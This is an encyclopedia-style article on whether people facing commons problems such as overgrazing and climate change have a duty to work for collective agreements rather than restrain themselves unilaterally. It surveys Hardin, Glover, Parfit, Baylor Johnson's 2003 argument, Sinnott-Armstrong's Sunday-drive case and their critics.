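# The duty to work for collective political solutions instead of personal abstention

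## Shared resources and small contributions: the problem before 2003

The duty to work for collective political solutions is a position in moral philosophy about harms that arise only from many people's combined acts, such as climate change and overfishing. A person who wants to prevent such a harm can practise unilateral restraint, which means cutting their own contribution without any agreement that others will do the same. Or they can work for a collective agreement, such as a law or treaty, that coordinates everyone's restraint, usually with monitoring and penalties. Defenders of the position hold that each person's main duty is to work for the agreement, and that cutting back alone comes second or is no duty at all. Baylor Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, argued for it from environmental cases, and the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Elizabeth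 Cripps later reached similar conclusions with different arguments. People who worry about artificial intelligence now face the same choice, since a company that unilaterally stops building powerful systems may leave the work to its competitors.

The debate took its main example from ecology and its main difficulty from moral philosophy, and both were in place before Johnson wrote.

### The tragedy of the commons

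A commons is a shared resource that heavy use can degrade, such as a pasture, a fishery or the atmosphere. The economist William Forster Lloyd described unregulated grazing on British and Irish common land in 1833, but according to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, the idea became widely known only when the ecologist Garrett Hardin took it up more than a century later. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to every herder. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal, while everyone shares the damage to the grass. A tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource by many independent users, each of whom gains from using it and bears only part of the damage.

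Take ten herders. An extra animal earns its owner 1 and does 2 of damage to the pasture, which all ten bear equally, at 0.2 each. The owner comes out 0.8 ahead, the other nine lose 1.8 between them, and the group as a whole is 1 worse off. One herder's result depends on what she does and on how many of the others add an animal:

| Others who add an animal | She holds back | She adds an animal |
|---|---|---|
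| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

She does better by 0.8 in every row if she adds the animal. The same is true for the other nine herders, so if each does what is better for herself, all ten add an animal and each ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had. The herders can understand this and still all add an animal, because no herder can move from the last row to the first by changing only her own choice.

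Hardin proposed changing the payoffs through what he called "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". He argued that a bank robber treats the bank as though it were a commons, and that nobody proposes to stop robbers solely by appealing to their sense of responsibility. On the pasture, a fine of 1 for each extra animal would remove the incentive to add one. An extra animal would then bring its owner 0.8 minus 1, a loss of 0.2, whatever the others did. All ten herders have reason to vote for the fine, since it raises each herder's payoff from −1 to 0, and if it works nobody ever pays it. Hardin meant the argument to cover pollution too, where people put waste into a commons instead of taking fodder out.

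The word "tragedy" overstates how inevitable the ruin is. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described local communities that managed shared resources under rules they had made themselves, with none imposed from above. This work won her a Nobel prize in economics in 2009. It is evidence against the idea that only a state can supply the agreement, but it largely does not change Hardin's account of users who have no agreement.

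On the figures above, a herder who holds back alone gives up 0.8 and spares the others 1.8, so her effort is not wasted. But a neighbour may put one more animal on the grass she has left, and then the same damage is done by someone else's animal. The group may also be so large that nobody notices what she does. If ten thousand herders share the same total damage of 2, each bears 0.0002, and one animal can seem to make no difference to anybody.

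### The no-difference objection

That thought is the no-difference objection, the argument that a person has no duty to do something because the outcome will be the same whether or not they do it. It relies on a natural measure of what an act does, the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. Sandberg (2011), in *My Emissions Make No Difference*, calls this the act's marginal effect. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, showed that people making this objection treat several different arguments as one.

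Sometimes the mistake is about scale. A donor whose money saves one life may feel that it achieved almost nothing because the famine goes on, but the life matters as much as it would if nobody else were starving. The argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" is harder to dismiss. A scientist might use it to defend taking a job developing chemical weapons, and it also applies to the herder whose neighbour will graze any grass he leaves. Glover had no general refutation of it, but he pointed to side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle can campaign against the research without seeming a hypocrite, and may slightly shift opinion among colleagues. Glover conceded that these effects might not be enough in the case of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job in prospect.

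In discussing effects too small to notice, Glover distinguished two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a sharp line between outcomes. In an election, for example, a candidate one vote short loses, and votes beyond the winning one change nothing. A discrimination threshold is only the point at which people begin to notice an effect. Running a heater during a power shortage may lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second, which is a real effect even though nobody can feel it.

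Glover argued for counting such effects with a story about a village where a hundred defenceless people are eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. A week later they plan to do it again but now have moral scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and the loss of one is below anyone's discrimination threshold. Ten thousand beans disappear and the villagers go as hungry as the week before, yet no bandit has perceptibly harmed anyone. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, an act below the threshold counts as its fraction of the noticeable harm, so if a hundred such acts together make a noticeable difference, each has done a hundredth of it. He called this the principle of divisibility. On the large pasture, it means that the ten thousand losses of 0.0002 still add up to 2.

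The principle has a limit. If only one person in the country ignores the appeal to save electricity, the total never comes near what anybody could notice. Glover was inclined to count that person's harm as zero, and he accepted that the harm in an act can therefore depend on what other people are doing. For a similar reason, he distrusted the reply "what if everyone did that?" A state that disarms because it would be good if all states did, without considering how the others will react, may be the only one to disarm and may not survive.

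Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, treated the no-difference objection largely as bad arithmetic. People ignore small chances, for instance, when they should be working out expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Glover had called the chance of deciding a general election ridiculously small and had looked for other reasons to vote. Parfit did the multiplication. He put the chance for a voter in a large marginal American state at about one in a hundred million, and the population at two hundred million. If the better candidate's victory is worth an average of *b* to each American, the expected benefit of the vote is

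200 million × *b* ÷ 100 million = 2*b*.

So the vote does more good than harm as long as *b* is more than half the burden of casting it. This result depends heavily on the estimated chance. In a state that one party is certain to win, the vote could easily do more harm than good.

People also ignore small effects spread over many others. Parfit's fishermen share a lake, much as Hardin's herders share a pasture. By not limiting his catch, each fisherman catches somewhat more but lowers the total catch by a much larger number. He ignores this because the loss to each of the others is trivial. After a few seasons they cannot feed their children. Parfit offered two explanations of why they act wrongly. The first is that each imposes a large total loss on the others for a small gain of his own. The second is that each belongs to a group that together does great harm, which can make an act wrong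 even if it harms nobody by itself. He thought the second explanation less controversial where effects are imperceptible. He later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Even in its 1984 form, the appeal to groups gives an uncertain verdict on unilateral restraint. Parfit's version for benefits requires a person to join in only if she believes that enough others will. Under his version for harms, she acts wrongly by joining in if she believes that enough others are doing the damage. Both versions can be applied to overgrazing. If overgrazing is treated as a harm, a herder who adds an animal acts wrongly along with everyone else, which is how Parfit saw his fishermen. If holding back is treated as a contribution to saving the pasture, a herder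 has a duty to do it only if she expects enough others to do the same, and without an agreement she has little reason to expect that.

### Fairness and free riding

Fairness may seem to settle the matter without arithmetic. Free riding is enjoying the benefits of others' cooperation without doing one's share, as a fare dodger does on a bus that other passengers pay for. According to Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, members of a group have an incentive not to contribute when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a contributor is likely to lose more than she gains by contributing, and one person's decision has little effect on how much the others contribute. The ten herders fit this description. A herder who contributes by holding back loses 1 in earnings and gains 0.2 from better grass.

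Free riding requires that others cooperate. If nine herders have agreed to hold back and are doing so, a tenth who adds an animal takes advantage of them, but if nobody is holding back, she has no sacrifice to exploit. Parfit made a related point about contributions that would require a sacrifice and benefit no one. A person who declines to make them is not profiting at anyone's expense, so a reluctance to free-ride may not move her to contribute. It is much more clearly unfair to break an agreement than to decline to act as though one existed.

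### Consumers and citizens

While philosophers argued over whether small contributions count, environmental groups were asking the public to make them. The 1996 calendar of the Environmental Defense Fund, a large American organisation, listed ten ways to "save the Earth", among them recycling Christmas trees and keeping tyres properly inflated. The most political suggestion was to join the organisation. Michael Maniates (2001), in *Individualization*, used this list as an example of what he called the individualization of responsibility, a habit of blaming consumers for environmental damage and looking for solutions in what they buy, plant and recycle. He had seen the same habit in his own classroom. After thirteen weeks of a course on environmental problems, a colleague asked the class of about 45 students for solutions. Planting a tree took both of the top two places because of how the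 teachers combined the groups' lists, followed by recycling and riding a bike. The students remembered studying changes in policy and institutions, but found them messy and "idealistic".

Maniates's best argument is that even careful shoppers can choose only from what is for sale, which may not include the options that would matter most. They can choose a red car, a blue one, or perhaps a hybrid, but they cannot buy a decent public transport system, because political decisions determine whether there is one.

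He also thought that industry helped shift the blame. By his account, American container manufacturers spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat "bottle bill" referendums in California and Colorado, which were part of a campaign to make the industry responsible for reusing its containers. The manufacturers then promoted recycling, which leaves the work to households and local governments. He based this history mainly on interviews with people who had campaigned for the bills, and these are better evidence of how the campaign looked to them than of what the manufacturers intended.

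Maniates wrote that consumption choices are environmentally important, and he did not tell anyone to stop recycling. He asked people to think of themselves as citizens first and consumers second. He also claimed that individualization erodes people's capacity for political action, but a calendar, a classroom exercise and some interviews cannot establish that causal claim.

### Restraint or new rules

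By the start of the 2000s, the literature offered a herder two answers. She could reduce her grazing to a level the pasture could sustain if everyone did the same, whether or not the others did. Or she could try to change the rules for everyone. Parfit had made much the same distinction between moral solutions, in which people change, and political ones, in which their situation changes. He thought moral solutions were often better, partly because they need no enforcement, but he also thought situations were easier to change than people.

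Restraint of this kind sets a definite limit on the number of animals, but a duty to change the rules cannot be so exact. It is what Kant called an imperfect duty, one that leaves open how much a person must do and when, like the duty to help people in need. The herder may have a duty to work to introduce a fine on extra animals, but that duty does not specify how many evenings she must spend on it.

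The herders' problem also arises in political work. Parfit pointed out that a political solution is itself a public good, which benefits each person whether or not they helped to achieve it. Suppose a herder gives up 0.5 to persuade her neighbours to adopt the fine, and this raises the chance that they do by ten percentage points. Adoption is worth 1 to each herder, or 10 to the whole group. The expected value of her effort is therefore 1 for the group but only 0.1 for herself, so the group's expected gain is more than she gives up, but her own is less. Parfit thought this difficulty might be small in well-organised democracies, greater among nations with no government above them, and greatest where a ruling group opposes the change. He concluded that political solutions often need some people who will do their share for moral reasons. He did not ask whether those people must also keep their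 own animals off the pasture while they wait for an agreement.

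## 2003: Baylor Johnson argues for organising over cutting back alone

Johnson held that a herder who is working for an agreement may keep her animals on the pasture while she waits for it. He also asked whether it is wrong for a woman who understands global warming, and knows that cars contribute to it, to drive a gas-guzzling SUV, or to drive at all. He thought most people would give the Kantian answer that she should keep to the sustainable level whatever other people do. By that reasoning, nobody should drive an SUV unless the earth can tolerate everyone driving one, and a company that pollutes beyond the sustainable level should cut back even if its competitors do not.

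Johnson thought this answer was partly true but largely mistaken, because it treats acting alone as if it were doing one's part in a joint effort.

### The argument

His case against a duty of unilateral restraint has four steps.

1. In a tragedy of the commons, no one person's use is harmful. Only the total does damage.
2. A person's only reason to practise unilateral restraint is therefore to avert the tragedy.
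3. Without an agreement, she cannot reasonably expect her restraint to help avert it.
4. So she has no reason to practise it, and hence no moral duty to.

The claim that no single use is harmful is close to true by definition, because Johnson spoke of a tragedy of the commons only where no single user exceeds a sustainable rate. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, gives more concrete reasons to accept the claim. An extra sheep improves the land in some conditions. And since all the sheep graze at once and keep breeding, nobody can identify which animal took the pasture past its limit.

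Johnson had several reasons for thinking that restraint alone would fail. The payoffs discourage it, and a few greedy or ignorant herders can use up the grass that everyone else has saved. Protecting the pasture takes nearly universal restraint, which no herder has reason to expect, since they all know these facts and know that the others do too. Where people live off the commons, restraint tends to eliminate itself, because the scrupulous herders go out of business and leave the pasture to the others.

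Johnson argued that the herder still has reason to protect a resource that everyone depends on, and that a collective agreement might protect it. People may not reach one, but an agreement does not face the obstacles built into acting alone. Her duty is therefore to work for an agreement and to keep to it once it is in force, when breaking it would be free riding.

For Johnson, an effective agreement needs monitoring, penalties and a procedure for changing its rules. He had in mind mainly laws and treaties, such as green taxes and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though he allowed that custom could be enough. He also counted dividing a pasture into private plots as an agreement, because the community has to recognise and enforce the owners' rights.

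### The rules of the game

Hardin's reasoning makes ruin look certain, yet real communities often avoid it. To explain this, Johnson wrote down the rules of a game in which ruin really would be certain:

1. The players' only incentive is to get as much as they can from the commons.
2. They can communicate only by increasing or reducing their use of it.
3. They share the pasture but not the herds, so everyone bears the cost of an animal whose owner keeps the benefit. Any player can take what another leaves.

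The rule about shared pasture and private herds describes any commons without an agreement, but the limits on motive and communication seldom apply to real people. People have ethical scruples, care what their neighbours think, fear retaliation and can talk to each other. Johnson thought the limit on motive nearly held where use is very profitable and the damage seems uncertain, distant or somebody else's problem, or where a firm might not survive a handicap that its competitors do not share. The limit on communication nearly holds where a resource has a great many users who cannot easily reach one another.

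A herder who just reduces her own herd chooses to accept the game's limit on communication. The others learn only that there are fewer animals on the grass. Johnson thought this was the main reason such efforts fail. An organiser can warn the other herders of the danger, suggest rules and discuss what to do about cheats. She can also appeal to their concern for the common good, a motive the game leaves out. If she succeeds, the agreement changes the payoffs, because overuse now brings a penalty and a herder who holds back can expect her share of the grass to be there next year.

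The rule about shared losses is hard to reconcile with the claim that no single use is harmful. If an extra animal causes a loss that everyone shares, its owner imposes most of that loss on other people. Johnson could reply that each person's share is too small to count as a harm, but Glover's bandits could say the same about taking one bean from each plate.

Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Is there an obligation to reduce one's individual carbon footprint?*, rejects the claim directly. In her example, Paula decides each day whether to cycle to work or to drive the 25 kilometres there and back, which emits about ten kilograms of carbon dioxide. The emissions would be harmless if few other people drove, but Paula knows that many do. Schwenkenbecher argues that an otherwise harmless act can become wrong because of what others are doing. She admits that this is an unusual idea of harm and that it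 raises awkward questions about many everyday acts. If she is right, Paula has a reason to cycle that does not depend on whether cycling will avert climate change, and Johnson's second step fails along with his first.

### Murder, poison and pebbles

Johnson tested his argument on three cases in which restraint is plainly a duty. The first is murder. Johnson argued that a murderer's inability to stop other people from murdering does not excuse him, because every murder has its own victim. Unlike a herder who holds back, a murderer who holds back prevents a harm whatever others do.

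Next he imagined a poisoner who kills with many small doses, each harmless by itself. This looks more like overgrazing, since only the total does damage. But the poisoner gives every dose, so he controls the total, and his victim will live if he stops.

In a harder case, people are throwing pebbles onto a pile growing on top of an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, but enough of them will crush him, and no thrower can save him by holding back. Johnson accepted that this was close to his own case. He listed three further features of a typical commons and said that if the pebble case had all of them, he would have to conclude that nobody had a duty not to throw.

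One feature is how much a person loses by holding back. A herder loses a good deal, but someone with a pebble in her hand usually loses nothing by keeping it, and then it is clearly wrong to throw. Johnson compared restraint to a bet with a fixed prize, which becomes more reasonable as the stake falls or the odds improve. When people lose little by restraint, the stake is low, and the odds are better too, because more people are likely to join in. He then imagined a dictator who will imprison or kill anyone who refuses to throw. Johnson would admire those who refused but tend to excuse those who threw. He still found it difficult to call the throwers blameless, and concluded that the prospect of a heavy loss weakens the duty of restraint without removing it.

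One person's restraint may also reward somebody else. If the dictator pays for every pebble thrown, other people will pick up the pebbles that scrupulous people drop, and a single tireless thrower could kill the man alone. Johnson gave this little weight, since greed is no excuse for helping to kill someone. He had more sympathy for a thrower who could not feed his family without the money, but that is again a point about the cost of abstaining.

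So he relied mainly on the absence of an agreement. He argued that people already agree that one should not contribute to the harm or death of innocent people, and that throwing a pebble breaks this agreement. A commons problem typically arises when changed conditions make a harmless practice dangerous, before people have agreed how to respond. He gave greenhouse gases as an example. Most people in developed countries were at least dimly aware that their emissions were a problem, but there was no public consensus that they had to change their habits, let alone that the habits were immoral.

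### The missing agreement

This relies too heavily on the word "agreement". Elsewhere in the article, it means a working scheme with monitoring and penalties, which assures people that others will hold back too. In the pebble case, it means only a widely shared moral belief, which doesn't give people that assurance. Everyone in the dictator's crowd may believe that it is wrong to help crush a man and still take part.

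If a shared belief is enough to create a duty, then each person in that crowd has a duty to hold back, even though doing so will accomplish nothing. Johnson accepted this, at least as a duty that a heavy enough sacrifice might override. But his argument about the commons was that nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that accomplishes nothing. If the duty instead requires a working scheme, he would have to say that people in the crowd are allowed to throw, because they have no such scheme.

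The shared belief may also apply to more than he wanted. He stated it as a rule against contributing to harm, and emissions contribute to harm. He could answer that people take time to see that a familiar activity now falls under the rule. This is a reasonable excuse for someone who has not noticed the danger, but a much weaker one for the driver in his opening example, whom he describes as understanding global warming and knowing that cars contribute to it.

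A person might also be bound by limits that do not come from any agreement. Hickey (2023), in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and “Pre-Institutional” Limits on Resource Appropriation*, names Johnson among the philosophers who doubt this. The paper concerns a resource that nobody owns, the earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without dangerous climate change. Hickey draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who thought that people could take unowned resources without everyone's consent, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. Locke based this on a right to the means of staying alive. On this view, someone who uses a scarce resource for luxuries while others need it to survive violates their right, whether or not a government has assigned shares and whether or not his own restraint would save the resource.

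This challenges the claim that averting the tragedy is the only reason for restraint. But it is hard to say how much a person may use. Hickey also develops an account from Kant's ideas about freedom, and holds that people must do at least what the less demanding of the two accounts requires. The result is a range of permissible use. Fixing exact shares within it would presumably still take an agreement, but someone whose use is far outside the range can know it is too much without an exact figure.

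### The duty to organise

Somebody has to give up time and effort, and perhaps take other risks, before an agreement can exist. Johnson called working for one the first obligation of people who face a tragedy of the commons, and he derived it from a general duty to promote the common good. The obligation may require a person to act alone, since someone has to start. Johnson agreed with the Kantian answer that a person should do the right thing without waiting for others, but he thought the right thing was to organise.

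Johnson called the duty to work for a collective agreement an imperfect duty because there is no way to specify how much time and effort a person owes. The duty to keep an agreement is much more definite. It requires people to stay within the limits even when this is a burden and they suspect that some others are cheating. Johnson thought it essential that people recognise this duty, because monitoring is unlikely to catch every cheat, and an agreement will probably fail unless most of the people it covers feel bound by it even when nobody is looking.

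A general duty to promote the common good applies to everyone, so it does not explain why the herders should do more for their pasture than a passing stranger should. Kahn accepts this duty but adds another, which applies to the herders because they use the land. People must take reasonable precautions against contributing to harm, as someone putting on a firework display must. A herder could avoid contributing by removing all her animals, but this is too much to ask if her family lives off them, and it would probably not save the pasture anyway. Working for an agreement is a precaution she can reasonably be expected to take. The argument should also appeal to people who think they must avoid harming others but deny that they have a duty to promote the common good.

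It gives less support to unrestricted use in the meantime. Kahn thinks a person probably must avoid contributing to a serious harm when avoiding it is not too burdensome, each contribution makes things worse, and there is no moral reason to contribute. A herder who depends on her sheep for survival does not meet these conditions, but someone driving for fun may well, if a single drive makes the climate any worse.

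One objection to asking people to organise is that they can free-ride on political work too, as Parfit had seen. Getting them to organise would then require a further agreement, which would itself require another. Johnson admitted that this temptation is always present and that an organiser may fail, but he denied that she faces the worst features of the commons. Nobody can take the benefits of her efforts the way a neighbour's sheep can eat the grass a herder has saved. She can also talk to the others, which the players in his game cannot do.

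This is a good answer to the charge that organising must be as futile as holding back. It does not remove the free-rider problem, since the organiser's efforts may still be worth more to the group than to her. She needs a motive other than her own gain, and Johnson relied on the fact that people often have one. Her opponents can also undo her work by campaigning against the agreement, even if they graze no extra sheep. Johnson knew that some would, and he thought that people and firms who actively opposed collective agreements fully deserved condemnation.

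### Reasons to cut back all the same

Johnson denied that unilateral restraint is a duty, but he thought it was usually permissible and perhaps praiseworthy. It could be wrong if it severely deprived a person or her dependants, or if it became a substitute for organising. He took the second danger seriously because restraint is much more comfortable than organising. A person who turns down the heating has done something definite, and she decides how far to turn it down. If she joins a campaign, other people may ask for more time and money than she planned to give, and she may see no progress for years.

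He nonetheless gave three good reasons for cutting back. One was morale. Organising can feel slow and impersonal, and people who feel better for doing something concrete may keep going with the more important work. He called another "pioneering", a term he credited to Faye Duchin. People who live without cars may know best where a town needs public transport, and people who have lived in solar houses can say whether the designs work. In rare cases, individual purchases of a new technology might even be enough to solve a problem.

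The last reason is credibility. Many people think it is hypocritical to demand changes without having made them oneself. On Johnson's view they are mistaken, since a person can consistently support a rule without following it before it exists. But an organiser still has to persuade these people, and she may need to cut back to convince them that she is sincere and that her proposal is workable. If so, her duty to organise will sometimes require her to cut back as a means of persuasion, as Johnson accepted in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011).

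### Emissions and large users

The case against acting alone is strongest on a shared pasture, where the grass that one herder leaves can feed another's sheep. Johnson conceded that carbon dioxide is different, because when one person emits less, nobody else gains an incentive to emit more. He argued instead that a person who cuts back bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. That helps explain why few people cut back, but it does not show that cutting back achieves nothing.

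He may have conceded too much. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, point out that other people do have an incentive, because a person who buys less fuel slightly lowers its price. The effect on the price is tiny in a large market, but a correspondingly large number of buyers respond to it, so their response does not become negligible. In their model, the part of a person's cut that remains after others have responded is

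*S*′ ÷ (*S*′ − *D*′),

where *S*′ is how much the quantity supplied rises when the price goes up by one unit, and *D*′, a negative number, is the corresponding change in the quantity that other consumers demand. If supply and demand respond equally strongly, half the cut remains: someone who gives up ten litres of petrol reduces the total by five. If supply responds three times as strongly as demand, the total falls by seven and a half.

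So part of the saving goes to other users, as on the pasture, but not all of it. Kaufmann and colleagues advise concerned consumers that they do have an impact and should change their behaviour if they care about it. One exception is a market in which the government caps total output, because somebody else can then buy whatever one buyer leaves. A binding cap, one form Johnson's collective agreement could take, can therefore make further restraint by individual buyers pointless.

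Hale (2011) makes a more radical challenge in *Nonrenewable Resources and the Inevitability of Outcomes*. He estimates that at least a trillion barrels of oil remain in the ground, and that burning them would release about 115 billion tons of carbon. He expects all of it to be burned eventually, as long as people have machines that need oil and companies can extract it at a profit. A driver who uses less changes only who burns the oil and when. Delay helps little, because a large part of the carbon will stay in the air for many thousands of years. In the formula, *S*′ is zero in the long run, so nothing remains of the driver's cut.

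This would supply the futility Johnson's argument needs. But Hale directs the argument at collective cuts as well as individual ones, so it would also count against an agreement that merely slowed the burning, though not one that kept the oil in the ground. Hale's prediction also assumes that no alternative energy source makes the remaining oil unprofitable to extract. Without that assumption, lower demand for oil can leave some of it unburned.

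If any of a driver's cut in emissions remains, her restraint has no reasonable chance of success only in the sense that she cannot prevent climate change alone. She may still make it very slightly less bad. Johnson called such contributions a drop in the bucket, but accepted that this did not mean they do no good. By his own comparison with a bet, a small chance of doing good can be worth taking when it requires little sacrifice. He also wrote that he had no important disagreement with Parfit, but Parfit thought the fishermen who did not limit their catches were acting wrongly. For emissions, Johnson's argument supports only the claim that a person may do more good by putting her effort into organising than into restraint. That is plausible, but he did not estimate how much good either would do.

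Johnson also set aside cases in which one user can ruin the commons alone, where it is false that no single use is harmful. His replies about murder and poison suggest that such a user must hold back without waiting for an agreement, because that user, like the poisoner, controls the fatal amount. The replies are less helpful when there are two such users. Neither can save the commons by holding back if the other goes ahead, so the argument that restraint is futile would excuse them both. Yet each would do enough damage to destroy the commons, and so seems more like the murderer than the herder.

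The exclusion is also hard to keep separate from the main argument. To show that restraint would fail, Johnson supposed that a small group, or even a single herder, might keep adding animals until all the grass the others had saved was gone. But such a herder would by then be using the pasture unsustainably by himself, so the argument would not cover him or excuse him from cutting back.

Companies may fall between the small user and the lone destroyer. Johnson thought we could not expect them to adopt costly environmental measures voluntarily, because doing so would put them at a disadvantage and they might not survive. He noted that a firm may still act early if it expects a law to require the same of everyone, and that it loses money if the law is never passed. These points concern what firms are likely to do, and they do not settle what a firm owes when it is responsible for, say, a tenth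 of the damage. Such a firm cannot ruin the commons alone, but the effect of its cutting back would be far from negligible.

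## 2005: Sinnott-Armstrong on the Sunday drive and the duty to press governments

Johnson's argument is weakest for emissions, because a driver who cuts back probably does a little good. The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, denied that she does any. He still reached a conclusion close to Johnson's, that citizens have a duty to press their governments to deal with climate change but no duty to reduce their own emissions.

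### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong's example is a drive in a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a sunny Sunday afternoon. The driver is not going to work or to the shops, and he does not need the drive to cure a depression. He wants the views and the feeling of power, and a hybrid would not accelerate as well. The case is deliberately frivolous because, if people have a duty to cut their emissions, it ought to apply when nothing important weighs against it.

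Sinnott-Armstrong took the seriousness of climate change for granted and held that the United States has a special obligation to limit it and adapt to it. But he denied that a government's obligation automatically passes to its citizens. In his example, the government ought to repair a dangerous bridge. If it fails to, a citizen has a duty to urge it to do so, but does not acquire a duty to repair the bridge himself, or even to fill one crack, although the bridge would be safe if everyone filled one.

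The bridge case shows that a private duty does not follow from the public one alone, though something else might still support it. For instance, if most of the neighbours were filling cracks, someone who stayed at home would be free riding.

Sinnott-Armstrong looked for a moral principle that would condemn the drive. He asked whether each candidate was believable and whether it applied. A ban on emitting greenhouse gases applies, but it would also forbid vigorous exercise, since people who exercise breathe out more carbon dioxide. Other principles were believable but, he argued, did not apply to the drive. This search can't prove that no suitable principle exists, and his critics need to find only one that he missed or dismissed too quickly.

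### Does the drive cause harm?

The most obvious candidate is the harm principle, which forbids causing harm to others. It would forbid the drive if one person had to breathe all the car's exhaust. But the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, which will happen whether or not this man goes out on Sunday, and which his driving could not cause unless a great many other people were emitting too.

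Sinnott-Armstrong saw that an act can cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth who joins in is neither necessary nor sufficient for the death, yet he plainly helps to cause it. Sinnott-Armstrong called him a cause because he intends the harm and because his act is unusual. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, but people call the match the cause because oxygen is always there. The Sunday driver intends only to have fun and does what many others do. Sinnott-Armstrong compared him to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

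On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, the drive does not make climate change worse either. It would do so only if some person or animal suffered more, and he thought that none would. The amount of carbon dioxide involved is tiny. *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* (Vance 2025) calculates that adding the carbon dioxide from one gallon of fuel to the atmosphere is like adding a drop from an eye-dropper to a flood one metre deep and more than forty times the area of Vatican City.

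The two tests for causation are much less convincing than the numbers. In *Don't Join the Joyride*, Skjerve and Lavik (2019) imagine a man, Arthur, who hates people and wants to damage the environment. He sets up a big petrol engine behind his house and runs it for an hour each Sunday. His act is unusual and meant to do harm, so by Sinnott-Armstrong's tests he is a cause of climate change, while a driver who emits exactly as much is not. That cannot be right, because Arthur's hatred tells us about his character but doesn't change the effect of his emissions.

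One argument for the test of unusualness was that blaming people usually backfires when they are behaving no worse than everyone else. This may be a good reason not to scold the driver, but it is irrelevant to the effects of his exhaust. Skjerve and Lavik add that owning slaves was once common too. However, a slave owner's act is harmful by itself, so the comparison does not fully answer the point about tiny contributions.

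The test of intention also fails. Vance changes the cliff case so that everyone pushing the car wants only light exercise. They foresee the passenger's death but do not intend it. A jogger sees that his help will make no difference and joins in for the exercise. He acts wrongly even though he intends no harm.

### Universal laws, virtues and groups

Under Kant's universal-law test, a person may act on a maxim, the principle behind his action, only if he could will that everyone act on it. Johnson had described a Kantian answer to the problem of the commons, in which each person uses only as much as the resource could sustain if everyone did the same. Sinnott-Armstrong separated two ideas that this answer combines. The first is that an act is wrong if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it. He objected that it would be disastrous if nobody had children, yet a person who decides not to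 have any does nothing wrong.

The other idea, Kant's own, is that some maxims contradict themselves when everyone adopts them. A false promise is the standard example, because if everyone made false promises when it suited them, nobody would believe a promise. Sinnott-Armstrong found no such contradiction in the drive. The driver's maxim is to have some harmless fun, and everyone could act on that. He does not aim to emit greenhouse gases, since he would enjoy the afternoon just as much in a car that emitted none.

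This makes the test too easy to pass. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river could say that his maxim is to save money, and that he would be just as happy if the waste vanished. If people may leave the foreseen effects of an act out of its maxim, much ordinary pollution will pass. Kant asked not only whether a person could conceive of a law but also whether he could will it. The second question is awkward for Sinnott-Armstrong's ideal citizen, because he is campaigning for a law against what he is doing.

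The virtue principle forbids acts that express a vice. Sinnott-Armstrong argued that the drive expresses a desire for fun rather than the vice of wastefulness, and he saw no vice in fun that harms nobody. He accepted that the world would be better if people were more moderate and loved nature more. He also allowed that people might be right to condemn wasteful driving in general and to raise their children to be ashamed of it. But he considered such standards moral ideals, which a person can fall short of without violating an obligation.

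That distinction is sound as far as it goes, since someone who gives nothing to a particular charity may be less generous than she could be without doing wrong. But half of the reply depends on the drive being harmless. If the drive contributes to serious harm in a way that matters, then taking it for a trivial pleasure shows a lack of concern for other people, which is a worse fault than a lack of generosity.

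The group principle forbids an act that makes a person one of a group whose acts together cause harm, whether or not the act causes harm by itself. Sinnott-Armstrong replied with the example of an airport so noisy that passengers cannot hear the announcements and miss their flights. In it, he says loudly that he wishes everyone would be quiet. The noise will cause harm whether or not he speaks, and it seems harsh to call his remark immoral.

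Vance thinks the example is persuasive only because so little is at stake. In his version, the airport staff are paging a passenger who is carrying a kidney for transplant, and have handed out leaflets explaining that the noise is likely to do harm. The patient will die if the passenger misses her flight. A traveller who has read the leaflet and goes on chatting loudly does seem to act wrongly, even though one voice makes no difference. Vance therefore keeps the group principle but limits it to cases where the group's harm is severe, the contributor intends or foresees it, and she would lose little by staying out. In such cases, contributing is wrong unless something outweighs it. The Sunday drive meets all three conditions.

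### Clean hands and politics

Sinnott-Armstrong did not mean this as permission to do nothing. Citizens can protest against bad policies, vote for candidates who will make the government act, support environmental organisations and boycott the companies that do the most damage. He approved of people who withdraw to a simple life and burn very little fuel, but thought they were wrong to suppose that this was enough. He argued that efficient cars, insulated houses and private windmills do little or nothing to stop global warming. In his view, people's real obligation is to get governments to do their job, and he concluded that it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make Sunday drives illegal.

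Sinnott-Armstrong answered the charge that such a driver is a hypocrite by denying that people must already refrain from whatever ought to be illegal. If the government ought to raise the petrol tax, a driver who thinks so has no duty to pay the extra amount voluntarily, because his payment would not solve the problem. Similarly, he may have a duty to help make gas guzzlers illegal but no duty to give up his own in the meantime. He is consistent as long as the rule he asks for would bind him too. He would be a hypocrite if he told his neighbours to give up their cars voluntarily and kept his.

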